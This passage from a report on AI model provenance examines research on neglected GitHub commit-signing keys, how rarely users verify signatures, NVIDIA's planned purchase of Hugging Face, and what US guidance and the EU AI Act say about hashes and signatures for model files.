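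### What happens to neglected keys

In *Analysis of Commit Signing on Github*, Shittu, Sadik and colleagues (2026) followed 71,694 developers across about 16 million commits. Of the 61,364 who made commits outside the browser, only 3,643 (5.94%) had ever signed one themselves. 89% of all the developers had at least one signed commit, but this includes commits that GitHub signs automatically, with its own key, when people make changes on its website.

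Even among those who signed, the typical person signed 22% of their commits, and many later stopped signing while still active. Shittu and colleagues report that 42% stopped, but their breakdown by account age implies about 29%, so they presumably used two definitions.

About one in eight of the developers' own signatures failed GitHub's check. In 74% of these failures, GitHub didn't have the public key on record. The developer may have forgotten to upload it, put it on a different account or removed it later. The signature may be valid, but GitHub can't connect it to a person. A hospital would have the same problem if a lab signed a model with a new key and forgot to publish the public key.

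A commit that once passed the signature check can also fail it years later because the key has expired. Expired keys are the usual cause of the rare failures among signatures that GitHub itself creates on its website. More than half of the developers' keys that had an expiry date had already expired, and the owners of only about 16% of these expired keys had added another within a month of the expiry date.

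Shittu and colleagues emphasize that owners never revoked 99.81% of expired keys. This seems less serious than it sounds, because an expired key that hasn't been stolen doesn't urgently need revoking. But it does show that hardly anybody looks after old keys, and someone who doesn't look after them may not notice a theft.

Model publishers may do better than this because a lab releases only a few models a year, whereas a busy developer makes hundreds of commits, often from several machines. On GitHub, the developers who signed everything typically had 11 commits, compared with 308 for the others. Signatures tied to a login also avoid the problem of old keys, because the signing tool discards each key. A volunteer who signs with a bare key on an old laptop could still make all these mistakes.

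### How many people verify

There seems to be no count of how many users check model signatures. Counting them would be difficult because a user who checks a file on their own machine leaves no trace.

Indirect evidence from the older registries suggests that few people checked signatures. If many Java and Python developers had insisted on valid signatures in 2023, a large share of the signed packages they used would have failed the check. Developers would have complained, and maintainers would have fixed their keys. Instead, many signatures stayed broken. PyPI dropped GPG-type signatures in May 2023, around the time the security engineer William Woodruff reported that users couldn't verify many of them because the public keys were missing.

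Almost nobody checks a website's certificate by hand; browsers do it automatically. Programs that load models would probably have to check signatures by default before verification became common. Until they do, most of the checking will depend on hubs and on IT departments that write their own scripts.

### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

If hub policy matters this much, so does hub ownership. In September 2026 NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal* repeats NVIDIA's figures for the hub: 18 million users, at least 3 million models and 500,000 datasets.

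NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face still needs regulators' approval. In October, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* (Reuters, carried by NDTV) reported that the US Justice Department had been asking how the deal would affect competition, including whether NVIDIA would gain control of one of the main channels through which AI models reach users. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still hoped to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

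Pledges to keep a model hub open depend on who is in charge. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has pledged that Hugging Face will stay open to models, clouds and computing platforms from the whole industry. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Huang then resigned on 12 November, and EconoTimes reports his return to the job from 1 December.

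The purchase could help with signing, because NVIDIA already signs its own models and could bring the practice to a much larger hub. However, the reported pledges cover openness but not signatures. NVIDIA would also have a conflict of interest, because it publishes its own models and would decide which of its competitors' models get a badge and what the badge looks like.

All this matters mainly for unsigned models, because a new owner of the hub can't forge a publisher's signature.

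If Hugging Face required a signature on every upload, as Maven does, it would annoy many people for little benefit, because many of its 3 million models are student projects or experiments. It would be more practical to start with the few thousand most popular models. The hub could also publish its users' public keys, which would take little effort and let outsiders check existing signatures.

### What governments recommend

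Governments could also push publishers to sign. So far, the official texts with the most to say about hashes and signatures are ones that nobody has to follow:

| Text | Hashes | Signatures | Provenance records | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led guidance on AI data security (2025) | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Not required | Not required | A description of the training data | Yes, with exemptions for open models |
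| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Not required | Only on test reports | A description of the training data | Yes, but not in application yet |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) | Given as an example | Not required | A description of the training data | Only companies that sign up commit to it |

The US agencies NSA and CISA published the data security guidance in May 2025 with the FBI and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. They tell organisations to record where their data came from and to keep that history in a signed log that people can only add to. They recommend hashes to detect changes to data in storage or transit. They also want the original data signed, and each later revision signed by whoever made it.

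The agencies also recommend that people who compile datasets of web links attach a hash to every item, and that users discard any item that no longer matches its hash.

The advice is weaker for hospitals that use somebody else's model. The agencies want the developer to give assurances about its training data, including that none of the data was known to be compromised. The hospital would have no way to check these assurances. Earlier guidance from the NSA, CISA and others (April 2024) is more useful here because it covers the model itself. It recommends using signatures and checksums to confirm the origin and integrity of each artifact, and keeping a tamper-proof archive with hashes of each release.

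The agencies also recommend quantum-resistant signatures, but the common tools for signing models don't seem to offer them yet, so an organisation would have trouble following the guidance in full.

Guidance alone probably won't change much. Schorlemmer and colleagues looked for a rise in signing after the 2021 US executive order on software security and the guidance that followed, and found none. They studied public registries, where many contributors are volunteers, so they would have missed any effect on companies that sell to the government. Buyers can do more, because their contracts bind suppliers. A group of hospitals, for example, could require signatures and published hashes in their purchasing contracts.

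### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act is binding, but it mainly covers documents rather than files. Since August 2025, companies that release a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, have had to keep technical documentation, including the type and origin of the training data, and publish a summary of the training content. Neither has to include a hash, so if a company says it trained on a certain public dataset, readers can't tell which version it used or whether it removed anything first.

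A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. It still has to publish the summary. As a result, the models whose files an outsider can check often have the least documentation about how they were made.

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include some medical software. Their documentation must describe where the training data came from, and their makers must take suitable measures against poisoned data and tampering with pre-trained models. Hashes and signatures would be an obvious way to meet part of this duty, but the Act lets makers choose their methods. The only signatures it requires in the documentation are on the test reports, which the responsible people must date and could sign by hand.

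(The Act also requires companies to mark AI-generated text and images in a way that machines can read. That helps people recognise a model's output, and has nothing to do with whether the model's files are genuine.)

The code of practice comes closest to what a verifier needs. It is a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can use to show they comply with the rules for general-purpose models. Its documentation form has an entry for evidence of the model's authenticity and suggests a hash if the company distributes the files. The entry applies only where such evidence is available, and the company doesn't have to make the form public. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out, so it did not commit to filling in the form for Llama.

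For a model offered only as a service, the form suggests giving the service's web address instead. The address is poor evidence because the company can change the weights behind it at any time.

### Rules that rely on access

Other rules rely on outside inspection of the developer. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must give access through its API or by other means, which can include the source code. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on access, through annual audits from 2028.

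An inspector with these powers can learn things that no signature would reveal, such as what a lab found in its own safety tests. But the hospital can't repeat the inspection, so it has to trust the inspector's competence and independence. The lab could also show the inspector a different model from the one it sells.

Hashes would help with this last problem and take very little work. If the Commission's experts or an auditor in Illinois listed the hashes of the model files they examined, anyone with a copy of the model could check whether the findings applied to it. For a closed model, the lab would also have to attest that its public service runs those files.
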